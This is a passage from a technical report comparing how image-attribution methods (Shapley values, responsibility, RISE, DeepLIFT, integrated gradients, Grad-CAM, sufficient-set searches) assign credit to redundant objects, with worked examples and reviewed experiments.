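| Capped sum | 3, 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Maximum | 1, 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Maximum | 3, 1 | 3 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Sigmoid of the sum | 5, 4 | 0.278 | 0.222 | 0.256 | 0.244 |
| Sigmoid of the sum | 5, 2 | 0.356 | 0.143 | 0.306 | 0.193 |

The Shapley value uses only images in which each object is fully present or fully absent. The capped sum and the maximum agree on those images when the evidence is 1 and 0.9, so their Shapley values are the same. The order in which objects are detected along a brightness path has no influence. But the Shapley value also ignores evidence beyond the ceiling, so under the capped sum, an object with evidence of 3 gets no more credit than one with evidence of 1.

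Shapley values change only slightly when the stronger of two nearly equal objects becomes the weaker. If the model outputs the maximum of the two objects' evidence, the weaker object gets half of what it could produce alone, and the stronger one gets the rest. When B's evidence rises from 0.999 to 1.001 while A's stays at 1, B's Shapley value rises from 0.4995 to 0.501, whereas integrated gradients moves all the credit from A to B.

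The two methods also differ on the earlier example, min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3). IG gives everything to x₁, while the Shapley value gives ½ to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result. Both inputs are needed here, so neither is redundant. In the corresponding redundant case, max(x₁, x₂) at the same input, IG gives 0 and 3 and the Shapley value gives 0.5 and 2.5.

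A Shapley value also depends on what counts as absence. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three common choices: replacing the absent parts with one fixed baseline, averaging over many reference inputs, or averaging over all inputs that agree with the visible parts. The last choice can credit an object that the network ignores. Suppose a network responds only to dog A, but A and B always appear together in the data. Seeing B then makes A certain, so the expected output is as high with only B visible as with only A visible, and B gets half the credit.

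The shares also depend on how the image is divided into parts. Suppose that dog A fits into one patch, while dog B covers two patches and the network needs both patches to recognise B. Both of B's patches come before A in only a third of the orders, so A gets ⅔ of the credit and each of B's patches gets ⅙. If either of B's patches were enough on its own, all three patches would get ⅓, and B's total would double from ⅓ to ⅔, even though each dog is enough alone in both cases.

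### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, developed a score for the question of how many other changes are needed. It builds on a definition of causation in which something can be a cause even if removing it alone would change nothing. It is enough that the outcome would depend on it after some other changes. If k is the smallest number of such changes, the degree of responsibility is

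1/(k + 1)

and something that is not a cause has a responsibility of 0.

Their main example is an election that one candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. No single vote makes a difference, so a test that changes one vote at a time finds no cause. If five voters switched sides, the result would be 6 to 5 and each of the six remaining votes would be decisive. Each of the 11 voters therefore has a responsibility of 1/6. In an election won 6 to 5, each of the six winning voters would have a responsibility of 1.

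Chockler and Halpern also apply the score to computer systems. Suppose a system must satisfy some condition at least once, and does so in three of its states. Each state then has a responsibility of ⅓, and the system still meets the condition if any two fail. Three redundant dogs in a photograph each score ⅓ for the same reason.

Responsibility equals the Shapley value for redundant objects, but not in general. If an output requires at least m of n equal objects, n − m of them must be removed before the next one matters. Each object's responsibility is therefore 1/(n − m + 1), while its Shapley value is always 1/n. Responsibilities have no fixed sum. In the 11–0 election they add up to 11/6. In the example with three patches, A and both of B's patches each have a responsibility of ½, because each becomes decisive after one other patch is removed.

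Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021), in *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers*, applied this idea to pixels. A pixel causes the label if some set of other pixels can be masked without changing the label, but masking that pixel as well changes it. The score of 1/n applies to whole objects, not to their pixels. We have to mask much of dog B and probably most of dog A before a single pixel of A can change the label, so k, the number of pixels masked first, may be in the thousands.

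Finding the smallest such set is intractable for a real photograph, so their method starts with four regions and masks them in different combinations. If two redundant dogs lie in different regions, each of those regions has a responsibility of ½ and the two empty regions have 0. The method then subdivides the regions with non-zero scores and averages the results over many random divisions.

Finally, it adds pixels in order of responsibility until the original label returns. The result is a single set of pixels, which may cover only one dog even if the responsibility map marks both. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) presents a later version, a tool called ReX.

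### Hiding random parts

Another way to reveal redundant objects is to hide many parts at once, so that one dog is sometimes visible without the other. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, multiply the photograph by many random masks and run the network on each result. The score of a pixel is the average output over the masks that keep it:

RISE(pixel) = E[F(x ⊙ M) | M(pixel) = 1]

Here M is the mask, x ⊙ M is the masked photograph and E is the average over masks.

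Suppose that each of two redundant dogs is visible in half of the masks, independently of the other. Whenever dog A is visible, the output is 1. When A is hidden, the output is 1 only if B is visible, so its average is 0.5. The effect of keeping A is therefore 0.5. With n dogs, each visible with probability p, the effect is

(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

For five dogs and p = 0.5, each dog's effect is 0.0625, because the other four are rarely all hidden at once. The five effects add up to 0.3125, so they don't satisfy completeness. For two objects and p = 0.5, each object's effect equals its Shapley value, even if one object provides more evidence than the other.

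RISE scores a pixel by the average output when that pixel is kept, without subtracting the average when it is hidden. Each dog therefore scores 1, but the grass also scores high, because at least one dog is usually visible when the grass is. The grass scores 0.75 with two dogs and 0.969 with five. The five dogs hardly stand out on a scale that starts at zero, but all five are clear if the lowest score is shown as black and the highest as white.

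Rescaling can't remove the random error, though. With ten dogs, the gap between the dogs' scores and the grass's is about 0.001. With 1,000 masks, each pixel is visible in about 500, and the typical error in the grass's score is about 0.0014, so noise can hide the gap.

Keeping fewer parts visible increases the contrast. At p = 0.1, the effect of each of five dogs rises from 0.0625 to 0.66. But the network must still recognise a dog from the parts that remain. Petsiuk and colleagues draw each mask on a coarse grid and enlarge it with soft edges, so a dog may cover several cells. If it covers four, all of them are visible in 1 mask out of 16 at p = 0.5 and in 1 out of 10,000 at p = 0.1. The soft edges also dim many pixels without hiding them, and *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that the score exactly equals the mean output with the pixel included only if we ignore this dimming.

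A RISE map that marks only one animal can still be correct. Petsiuk and colleagues found that, in a photograph of several sheep, the network recognised only the white sheep as sheep and confused the black one with a cow, so the black sheep did not give this network the same evidence as the white.

### DeepLIFT and the capped sum

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, shares the credit without hiding any part of the photograph. It runs the network on the photograph and on a reference input (the baseline), and records how much each unit's activity differs between the two. It then works backwards from the output, multiplying ratios of these differences where the gradient method multiplies slopes.

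The earlier network for the capped sum has the hidden unit h = ReLU(1 − a − b) and the output y = 1 − h. The reference is a = b = 0, and the photograph is a = b = 1.

- The argument of the ReLU falls from 1 to −1, a change of −2. Each object accounts for −1 of this, because the argument is a plain sum.
- The hidden unit falls from 1 to 0, a change of −1. The ratio of the changes is −1/−2 = ½, although the slope of the ReLU at −1 is 0.
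- Each object therefore contributes −1 × ½ = −½ to h, and +½ to y.

Shrikumar and colleagues call the rule for the sum the Linear rule and the rule for the ReLU the Rescale rule. For evidence of 1 and 0.9, the ratio is 1/1.9, so the scores are 0.526 and 0.474, the same as with IG. The two methods agree here because the ratio equals the average slope along the straight path.

DeepLIFT and integrated gradients (IG) can disagree when the network detects A first, because IG then gives A all the credit. DeepLIFT compares only the two ends of the path, so each object gets ½ if the evidence for both objects has risen from 0 to 1 by the end.

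The Rescale rule does not share credit under the maximum. If the network computes the maximum as b + ReLU(a − b), with a = 1 and b = 0.9, the ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 0.1, so their ratio is 1. A therefore scores 1, and B scores 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. Shrikumar and colleagues describe the same problem for the minimum, where the smaller input gets all the credit. Their remedy, the RevealCancel rule, separates the positive and negative contributions to each unit and averages over the two orders of adding them. For this network it gives A 0.55 and B 0.45, which are the Shapley values.

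Sundararajan and colleagues point out that two networks with identical outputs for every input can have different DeepLIFT scores, because ratios of finite differences do not obey the chain rule. An even split under DeepLIFT may therefore depend on how the network computes its output. IG avoids this problem, at least where the gradients exist.

### The smallest region that keeps or destroys the output

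Some methods look for a region instead of giving every pixel a score. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) defines the smallest sufficient region as the smallest part of the image that alone allows a confident classification, and the smallest destroying region as the smallest part whose removal prevents one. In the paper's example, a small area with part of a seal's face and whiskers was enough for over 90 percent confidence, while the destroying region was much larger.

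For redundant objects, the smallest sufficient region covers at most one object, while the destroying region must cover at least part of every object. The paper's goal is a single region that works well as both. Here, such a region must be larger than the smallest sufficient one, because a region that leaves one dog intact cannot destroy the output.

The smallest sufficient region also favours small objects. If two dogs are equally recognisable but one covers half as many pixels, the region will lie on the smaller dog. Blur IG has the opposite bias in the earlier example, where it gave all the credit to the larger dog.

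*Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) finds a sufficient region by optimisation. For each of several fixed areas, it searches for the smooth mask that produces the highest response. It then selects the smallest area at which the response reaches a chosen threshold.

The number of dogs the mask covers can depend on that threshold. Suppose two equal-sized dogs provide evidence a = b = 5, spread evenly over each dog, and the output is σ(a + b).

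| Threshold | Evidence needed | Smallest mask |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 0.99 | 4.6 | 92% of one dog |
| Probability of 0.999 | 6.9 | One dog and 38% of the other |
| 90 percent of the original logit | 9 | One dog and 80% of the other |

*What Pixels Are Enough?* presents a sufficiency method from 2026, SEAMS. The paper points out that a pixel can have a high sensitivity score even if other parts of the image contain the same information. SEAMS therefore optimises a soft mask so that the visible part preserves a chosen output. It minimises

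squared change in the output + 2α

where α is a budget that controls how much of the photograph the mask can keep. If the output is the class probability, the second dog is not worth its cost. Leaving out one of two dogs with evidence of 5 each changes the probability by 0.0066, which adds only 0.00004 to the first term. Keeping a dog that covers 10 percent of the photograph raises the second term by about 0.2.

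The result may change if SEAMS preserves something other than a probability, such as the network's summary vector for the whole image or its separate descriptions of the patches. These can differ between a photograph of one dog and a photograph of two, so the mask may need to include both dogs. The result also depends on what replaces the hidden pixels. SEAMS uses a mixture of a blurred copy and a distorted copy of the same photograph, and either copy can still provide evidence for a dog.

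### Listing every sufficient set

If one sufficient set hides the redundancy, a method can look for several. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, search for sets of parts that each keep the output above a threshold τ and have no parts in common. Their procedure works backwards:

- Mask the part whose removal lowers the output least, and repeat until every part is masked.
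- Restore the parts in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the output reaches τ. The restored parts form the first sufficient set.
- Mask this set permanently and search the remaining parts in the same way. Stop when they can no longer reach τ.

The procedure returns L sets if the output is the maximum of L separate patterns that each reach τ alone, but only one set containing all the patterns if the output is their minimum, because then all of them are needed. The list therefore distinguishes objects that are each enough from objects that are needed together. Masking all the listed sets always brings the output below τ, so together they form a destroying region, though not necessarily the smallest.

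The number of sets can differ from the number of objects. Suppose dog A has two patches with evidence of 2.5 each, dog B has two patches with evidence of 2 each, and the output is the sigmoid of the sum. At τ = 0.9, each patch of A is enough alone and B's patches are enough together, which makes three sets. At τ = 0.95, there is one set for each dog. At τ = 0.99, only A is enough, so the list has one set.

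The procedure can also miss redundancy when it puts parts of different objects in the same set. Suppose each dog has a head with evidence of 3 and a body with evidence of 1, and τ = 0.98, which requires total evidence of about 3.9. Either dog alone is enough, with a total of 4. But the search masks the two bodies first, because they matter least, and returns the two heads as the first set. The bodies total only 2, which is too little to reach τ, so the procedure finds no second set.

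In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divide the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of patches and look for minimal sets of patches that keep at least 90 percent of the original probability. They use a beam search, which adds patches to a fixed number of candidate sets (3 or 15 in their tests) and keeps the sets with the highest probabilities. An ordinary attribution map supplies the starting patches and suggests which to add next. If that map marks only one of two dogs, a search with few candidates may never reach the other.

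A structured attention graph displays the results. Each sufficient set appears at the top with the network's probability, and below it are smaller sets, each with one more patch removed. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes a user study in which these graphs helped people predict the network's response to partly covered images, while single heatmaps did not.

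*Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) searches a responsibility map instead of a fixed grid. Its tool, MULTEX, shows the network only the pixels inside a small circle at a random position. If the label differs from the original, MULTEX enlarges the circle, and if that fails, it moves the circle towards higher responsibility. Once the original label returns, it removes unnecessary pixels. Because the searches start in different places and look for local peaks, a search can find the second dog even if the first dog has higher scores.

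MULTEX requires only that the original label stay the most probable, unless the user also sets a minimum confidence. In a photograph of a tennis player, part of the player's shorts therefore counted as sufficient for "racket", even though it gave a confidence of only 0.25, which is rather weak evidence. The finding is still useful because it reveals an association that the network probably should not have learned.

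In general, no method can list every minimal sufficient set, because there can be too many. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening prove that an image with n parts can have as many of these sets as there are ways to choose half of the parts. Their example is an all-green image and a classifier that tests whether at least half of the pixels are green. With 49 patches, the maximum is about 63 trillion sets. Most of these sets overlap heavily, so the methods limit how much the listed sets can overlap or how many they list.

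### How many runs each answer needs

Occlusion takes relatively little compute partly because it never removes two objects at once. If each dog fits into one patch of a 14 × 14 grid, testing the patches separately takes 196 runs of the network, but finding the redundant pair by covering two patches at a time can take 19,110.

| Procedure on a 14 × 14 grid | Runs of the network |
|---|---|
| Cover each patch separately | 196 |
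| Cover every pair of patches | 19,110 |
| Cover every group of three | 1,235,780 |
| Find one sufficient set by masking backwards | 19,306 |
| Try every combination of patches | About 10⁵⁹ |

At 1,000 runs per second, the pairs take 19 seconds and the groups of three take about 21 minutes. Most dogs cover many patches of this grid, so even testing every pair would not show that the dogs are redundant. If we already know where the objects are, we can test combinations of whole objects instead, and there are only 4 for two objects and 32 for five. But we often make the map to find the relevant objects.

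An exact Shapley value for 196 patches would take too many runs to compute, so software estimates it from random orders, using about 196 runs per order. In a single order, the first of two redundant dogs to become recognisable gets all the credit, so the two share it only when the scores are averaged over many orders. With 100 orders, two equal dogs typically get between 0.4 and 0.6 each. Sundararajan and colleagues add that the partly filled images may differ greatly from the training data and so distort the scores. IG needs far fewer runs, and DeepLIFT needs one backward pass once it has the activities for the photograph and the reference.

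### Is an equal share right?

Sundararajan and colleagues argue that two inputs with the same role should receive the same attribution. For two interchangeable dogs, this rules out scores of 1 and 0 but allows 0 and 0, ½ and ½, or 1 and 1. The halves follow only if we also require completeness, so the argument for sharing depends on whether the scores should be parts of a total. That makes sense for dividing a cost or a profit, but two objects don't have to divide the ability to produce an output alone.

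Sometimes one of two sufficient causes seems to deserve all the credit. Chockler and Halpern describe two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. In a model that includes only the two throws, each child has a responsibility of ½. If the model also includes which rock hits the bottle, Billy's responsibility is 0. Suzy's is 1, or ½ if we refuse to consider a case in which Billy throws accurately and still misses.

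When IG credits only the dog that the network detects first, it treats that dog like Suzy's rock. The comparison is weak because the network receives both dogs at once in the actual photograph, and one comes first only in the series of dimmed images that IG creates. A maximum inside the network is a better match, since the stronger response blocks the weaker one. The responsibility methods for images cannot represent this difference, because their causal model contains only the pixels and the final output.

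Sarpong and Commey think that the question of which of two attributions is correct usually comes down to which axioms one prefers. In practice, the intended use narrows the choice. Hiding every dog from a classifier requires a destroying region, so a map of one dog would be useless. Checking that the classifier can recognise a dog without the grass requires a sufficient set, which can be a single dog. Shares are useful for comparing the dogs' combined contribution with the background's.

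The main problem with reporting only shares is that they don't show whether each object is enough on its own or all of them are needed. The scores below are for each of ten equal dogs.

| Score of each dog | Any one dog is enough | All ten dogs are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in output when it is removed | 0 | 1 |
| Output from this dog alone | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Degree of responsibility | 0.1 | 1 |

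A map of Shapley values would look the same in both cases, but removing a single dog would have no effect in one and eliminate the whole output in the other.

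## What do experiments on trained networks show?

The calculations so far used simple functions with known evidence for each object. In a trained network we don't know this evidence in advance, so an experimenter has to establish that the objects are redundant before judging whether a map is fair. Khakzar and colleagues did this by constructing redundant objects for an existing network.

### Two patches that are each enough

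They took a network trained on ImageNet, kept its weights fixed and started from an image of random noise. An optimisation procedure then drew two small patches on the noise. For the first patch, it minimised

distance of the output from a constant c + (F(both patches) − F(second patch alone))²

and it did the same for the second patch with the roles reversed. In the finished image, each patch alone therefore produces about the same output as both together. The procedure also kept moving the patches during the optimisation, so that the result would not depend on their position.

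Khakzar and colleagues applied nine attribution methods to these images. For each method, they added up the scores inside each patch and calculated the correlation between the two sums across images. They expected a low correlation from a method that credits only one patch.

In a separate experiment, they tested whether the methods credit a patch that has no effect. They generated 1,000 images, each with one patch for the class in question and a second, "null" patch for a different class. The optimisation ensured that removing the null patch did not change the output for the first class, whether or not the first patch was present.

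This report has not yet described some of the nine methods. Grad-CAM adds up the feature maps of a late layer, weighting each by its average gradient, and Grad-CAM++ uses different weights. Guided backpropagation passes only positive gradients back through the network. FullGrad combines gradients with the bias terms of all layers, and DeepSHAP estimates Shapley values with a procedure built on DeepLIFT. IBA adds noise to the network's hidden features and keeps the smallest region that preserves the information needed for the prediction.

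| Method | Correlation between two redundant patches | Relative credit of a null patch |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.703 | 0.704 |
| Gradient | 0.310 | 0.835 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.243 | 0.135 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.221 | 1.03 |
| IG | 0.212 | 0.534 |
| FullGrad | −0.130 | 1.00 |
| IBA | −0.223 | 0.211 |
| Grad-CAM++ | −0.571 | 0.452 |
| Extremal perturbation | −0.680 | 0.047 |

Extremal perturbation has the lowest correlation, as expected from a method that looks for a small sufficient region. In the example images, extremal perturbation and IBA tended to mark one patch, while most other methods marked both.

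Khakzar and colleagues did not test occlusion, but their construction largely determines the result it would give. If occlusion replaced a patch with the original noise, the output would hardly change, because the optimisation had minimised that change. Both patches would score close to 0, and the correlation would reflect only the optimisation's remaining errors.

### Correlation and equal shares

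The correlation measures whether the scores of the two patches rise and fall together from image to image, which they can do without being equal. If a method always assigns 90 percent of the total score to the first patch and 10 percent to the second, and the total varies between images, the correlation is 1.

A nearly even split can also have a negative correlation. If the scores of both patches vary equally strongly across images, the correlation equals

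(V_sum − V_difference) / (V_sum + V_difference)

where V_sum is the variance of the sum of the two scores and V_difference is the variance of their difference. The result is positive if the total credit varies more than the imbalance does. The table shows some examples in which the total varies independently of the split, with a standard deviation of 10 or 50 percent of its mean.

| Split between the patches | Correlation if the total varies by 10% | Correlation if the total varies by 50% |
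|---|---|---|
| Always 50:50 | 1 | 1 |
| 60:40, each patch ahead half of the time | −0.60 | 0.67 |
| 100:0, each patch ahead half of the time | −0.98 | −0.67 |
| 90:10, always the same patch ahead | 1 | 1 |

When a method splits credit 60:40 between two patches, the correlation can be −0.60 or 0.67, depending only on how much the total credit varies. Grad-CAM++'s correlation of −0.571 therefore does not prove that it credits one patch and leaves out the other. Extremal perturbation's −0.680 would be equally ambiguous by itself, but the example images and the method's aim support the conclusion that it credits only one patch.

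The value for IG is even harder to interpret because of completeness. The optimisation pushes every image towards the same output c, so if the baseline output is also constant, the IG scores for each image have almost the same sum. If the two patches received all of this credit, V_sum would be close to 0, and the correlation would be near −1 whether the splits alternated between 51:49 and 49:51 or between 100:0 and 0:100. The measured 0.212 suggests that a varying part of the credit fell on the noise around the patches, but it doesn't show how evenly IG divided the rest. The weaker patch's average share of the credit would have been more informative.

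Khakzar and colleagues warn that a method can look fair because it marks everything. Guided backpropagation has the highest correlation, but it also gives a lot of credit to the null patch. In another test, they placed two patches for different classes in one image and compared the maps for each class. The score ranges from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical maps). Guided backpropagation scored 0.555 and extremal perturbation scored 0.039.

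A method that marks everything can still have a low correlation. FullGrad gives the null patch even more relative credit, but its correlation is slightly negative. Of the nine methods, only Grad-CAM has a positive correlation and gives the null patch little credit.

### Photographs with several objects

The generated patches do not look much like a photograph of two dogs. The closest test on real pictures comes from geography. In *Explainable GeoAI*, Hsu and Li (2023) trained a VGG16 network to classify 826 images of terrain into eight types, such as volcanoes, craters and lakes. They compared Grad-CAM, occlusion using a black patch, and IG using a black baseline.

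In an image of several volcanoes, which the network classified with a confidence of 1.00, occlusion marked one volcano and the other two methods marked several. Hsu and Li also counted how often each method succeeded across the images to which a criterion applied:

| Criterion | Images | Occlusion | Grad-CAM | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies several objects of the same type | 73 | 30% | 71% | 79% |
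| Identifies several prominent features of one object | 214 | 31% | 81% | 89% |
| Clear map despite several high-contrast areas | 207 | 86% | 87% | 53% |
| Clear map despite low contrast with the background | 152 | 82% | 78% | 50% |

So occlusion failed to identify several objects in about 51 of the 73 images, and IG failed in about 15. This fits the earlier calculations, in which IG often shares credit where occlusion does not. But Hsu and Li give no numerical threshold for identifying an object, and a failure could mean that the map marked one object, none, or two out of five.

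Some of the successes behind IG's high figure may come from marking everything with sharp edges, including the second volcano. IG often highlighted edges and shorelines as well, which is why it did poorly on images with several high-contrast areas.

Hsu and Li explain the volcano map by saying that one volcano already saturates the output, so covering the others changes nothing. This explains why the other volcanoes stay dark, but not why one is bright. Occlusion marks a volcano only if covering it lowers the output, so the remaining volcanoes cannot have completely replaced the bright one. A fuller explanation, based on the exponential rule, is that the marked volcano may supply more evidence than the others, and rescaling the map then makes even a tiny drop in output look bright. Another possibility is that the network barely responded to the other volcanoes.

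The second row of the table concerns redundancy within one object. In an image of a meander, a river with a series of bends, occlusion gave most of the credit to a single bend, whereas Grad-CAM and IG marked several. Hsu and Li repeated the comparison on 540 images from another terrain data set and got similar results.

Grad-CAM can itself leave out objects, for a reason unrelated to saturation. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, show photographs of several dogs in which the Grad-CAM map marks only some of them. They explain this with an example of three feature maps, each with 80 positions. The maps respond to the object at 15, 4 and 2 positions, and the gradient is 1 at those positions and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM weights each feature map by its average gradient:

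15/80 = 0.19, 4/80 = 0.05 and 2/80 = 0.025

After rescaling, the second region is at 27 percent of full brightness and the third is at 13 percent, although the gradient is the same in all three. If two dogs activate different feature maps, perhaps because they face different ways, the one that activates fewer positions appears dimmer. Grad-CAM++ avoids this in the example by dividing each gradient by the sum of the gradients in its feature map, which gives all three maps a weight of 1.

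Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared the two methods on Pascal VOC photographs, whose annotations include a box around each object. They kept the pixels above a brightness threshold and calculated

marked area inside the boxes / (total area of the boxes + marked area outside)

With the threshold at a quarter of full brightness, the average score was 0.38 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.28 for Grad-CAM. With the threshold at half, the averages were 0.28 and 0.16. However, this score pools all boxes of a class. If there are two equal boxes, a map that fills exactly one scores 0.5, and so does a map that fills both and covers an area of background as large as the two boxes combined. Grad-CAM++'s higher scores could therefore come from finding more objects or from covering more of each object.

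They also asked 13 people without knowledge of the field to compare maps for 250 ImageNet photographs. On average, 44 percent of the votes went to Grad-CAM++, 22 percent to Grad-CAM and 34 percent to "same". These votes measure which map people think describes the object best. People may well prefer a map that marks every dog, even if the network used only one.

Neither of these studies first established that each object was enough by itself, so they do not measure how often IG or occlusion leaves out an object that the network could have used alone. The 30 and 79 percent from the terrain images are the closest available figures.

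### How often evidence is redundant

How much this matters in practice depends on how often networks have redundant evidence. Shitole and colleagues estimated this by running their search for sufficient sets on the 50,000 photographs of the ImageNet validation set with a VGG network. For 80 percent of the photographs, they found a sufficient set of at most 10 of the 49 patches.

They then counted how many sufficient sets each photograph has if no two of them may share a patch.

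| Search | One set | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations of the 10 most relevant patches | 87% | 9% | 2% | 0% |
| Beam search with 3 candidates | 84% | 11% | 2% | 0% |
| Beam search with 15 candidates | 79% | 15% | 2% | 1% |

With the widest search, about 18 percent of the photographs had at least two separate sufficient sets. The true figure is probably higher, since each wider search found more, and even the widest covers only a small part of all combinations. The paper also gives an average of 1.87 sets per photograph for the widest search, but its percentages imply an average of about 1.2.

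Two separate sets can lie on the same object. Shitole and colleagues show three different regions of one goldfinch photograph that the network classifies with high confidence. Redundancy between parts of the same bird raises the same problem for attribution, but a viewer is less likely to notice it, because a map that marks only the head still seems to show where the bird is.

The amount of redundancy also depends on the network. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, ran a similar search on 5,000 photographs with 13 networks. The networks included convolutional ones, which apply the same small filters across the picture, and transformers, which divide the picture into patches and combine information from all of them.

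Jiang and colleagues distinguish two ways a network can cope with missing parts. A disjunctive network has several small sufficient sets and can switch to another if one is incomplete. A compositional network uses larger sets, but removing a few patches from a set lowers its confidence only slightly. To measure this tolerance, they removed patches from each sufficient set one at a time and counted the subsets for which the network still gave at least half the original probability.

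| Network | Sufficient sets per photograph | Patches per set | Subsets that keep at least half |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, older training | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet-50, newer training (C2) | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional design | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T, a transformer | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| LeViT-256, a transformer that learned from a convolutional network | 12.6 | 5.5 | 254 |

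LeViT-256 is the most disjunctive network in this table, Swin-T is the most compositional, and ConvNeXt-T has both properties. The two versions of ResNet-50 differ only in their training. The newer one was trained on more heavily altered images and has over 60 percent more sufficient sets, so training for robustness seems to increase redundancy.

The sets may overlap, so these counts do not mean that a photograph typically contains ten interchangeable objects. Ten sets of six patches would have to overlap in a grid of 49 patches. Jiang and colleagues also stress that the differences are averages, and that any of the networks can behave either way on a particular photograph.

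Jiang and colleagues traced part of the difference to normalisation, which rescales activity inside a network. Layer normalisation rescales across all feature channels, whereas batch normalisation treats each channel separately. When they trained a ConvNeXt variant with batch instead of layer normalisation, the number of subsets fell from 3,090 to 673, and in a Swin variant it fell from 4,276 to 943. They suggest that with batch normalisation a few large activations can dominate the prediction, which makes the features combine more like logical ANDs and ORs than like a sum.

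IG's scores depend on how the network combines evidence. If a disjunctive network computes something close to the maximum over several sets, IG should give most of the credit to the strongest set, whereas if a compositional network adds up its evidence, IG should divide the credit more nearly in proportion to what each set contributes. Jiang and colleagues did not test IG, so these are predictions.

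### Does the network use the second object?

A map that leaves out an object may be correct, because the network itself may ignore that object. Żołna, Geras and Cho (2018), in *Classifier-Agnostic Saliency Map Extraction*, illustrate this with a data set in which every image consists of two identical halves. One classifier could use only the left half and another only the right. Both would make the same predictions, but a correct map for each would mark only the half it uses.

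Żołna and colleagues call this an extreme case, since two good classifiers are unlikely to use entirely separate parts of ordinary photographs. Jiang and colleagues found smaller differences when they made maps for one network and showed the marked regions to another. Regions chosen for older convolutional networks worked well for all types of network, but regions chosen for ConvNeXt networks worked much less well for the older ones. The older networks apparently rely on fewer features.

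Żołna and colleagues trained a separate network to find all the useful evidence in a picture by producing masks that confuse many versions of a classifier instead of a single one. In the example with two halves, the mask would have to cover both. In a test of how well the masks locate objects, the error fell from 53.5 percent with a single fixed classifier to 36.1 percent with many versions. The test used only the largest connected region of each mask, so it does not show whether the method finds two separate dogs. Such a mask also has a different purpose from an ordinary attribution map, because it can mark evidence that a particular classifier never uses.

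Attribution maps can also make the opposite error and mark an object that the network ignores. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) built a test in which they knew the correct answer. They arranged four photographs in a 2 × 2 grid, with the same class in the top-left and bottom-right corners. They then changed the network's connections so that the top-left output depended only on the top-left photograph. A correct map for this output must leave the other three photographs blank, even if the bottom-right one looks very similar to the top-left one.

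Integrated gradients passed this test almost perfectly, because the gradient for every disconnected pixel is zero. Occlusion also did well, since covering a disconnected photograph cannot change the output. Grad-CAM marked both photographs of the class. It averages the gradient over the whole feature map, so a map that responds to dogs highlights every dog, even if only one affects the output.

This weakens the evidence that Grad-CAM shares credit correctly. Khakzar and colleagues used a null patch from a different class, so their experiment could not detect this error. Some of Grad-CAM's 71 percent on the terrain images may also come from marking objects that merely activate the network's filters in similar ways.

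We can find out whether the network uses the second object in an ordinary photograph by running the network on four versions of it: with both objects, with only A, with only B, and with neither.

| What the network does | Both | A only | B only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either object is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| It uses only A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| It needs both objects | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
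| Each object adds half | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| It relies on the background | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A map that marks only A is correct in the second case, but in the first it leaves out an object that would have been enough alone. Occlusion uses only the first three columns and gives both objects a score of 0 in the first and last cases. Only the version with neither object distinguishes these two cases.

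With less extreme outputs, a single number can summarise the check:

F(both) − F(A only) − F(B only) + F(neither)

This number is −1 if either object is enough, 1 if the network needs both, and 0 in the other three cases. In the earlier sigmoid example, where the evidence is 5 for A and 2 for B, the output is 0.9991 with both objects, 0.9933 with only A, 0.8808 with only B, and 0.5 with neither. The number is therefore −0.38, which indicates partial redundancy. Object B alone raises the output from 0.5 to 0.88, but it has only 5 percent of full brightness on the occlusion map.

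The patches that Khakzar and colleagues generated meet the conditions of the first row by design. In the photograph of two traffic lights, IG marked mainly the right-hand light. Covering each light in turn would have been a more direct test than switching off neurons.

The check has the same weakness as occlusion, because whatever replaces a missing object can itself supply evidence. If the output stays high in the version with neither object, we should try another fill before concluding that the network relies on the background. The check also cannot distinguish a capped sum from a maximum, since the two functions can agree on all four versions. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to dim one object gradually and see when the output or the credit changes.

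### Insertion, deletion and pointing scores

Researchers usually judge attribution methods by standard scores, and some of these do not penalise a map for leaving out a redundant object.

The insertion and deletion tests restore or remove the highest-ranked pixels first. If f_t is the output after t of T equal steps, Jiang and colleagues define the insertion score as

Insertion = 1/(2T) × Σ (f_t + f_{t+1}), summed from t = 0 to T − 1

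This is the average height of the output curve. The deletion score is the same average during removal, so a low value is better.

Suppose that two objects, A and B, each fill 10 percent of the image, and that the output is 1 if at least one whole object is visible and 0 otherwise. One map ranks all of A first, then all of B, then the background. Another ranks A first, then the background, then B. Both have an insertion score of 0.9, because the output jumps to 1 once A is complete. Their deletion scores differ because the output falls to 0 when the removal of B begins, which happens after 10 percent of the image is gone with the first map and after 90 percent with the second.

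The table adds two other maps and a second network. This network computes the capped sum, and each object contributes evidence of 1, spread evenly over its pixels.

| Order of the pixels | Whole object needed: insertion | Whole object needed: deletion | Capped sum: insertion | Capped sum: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
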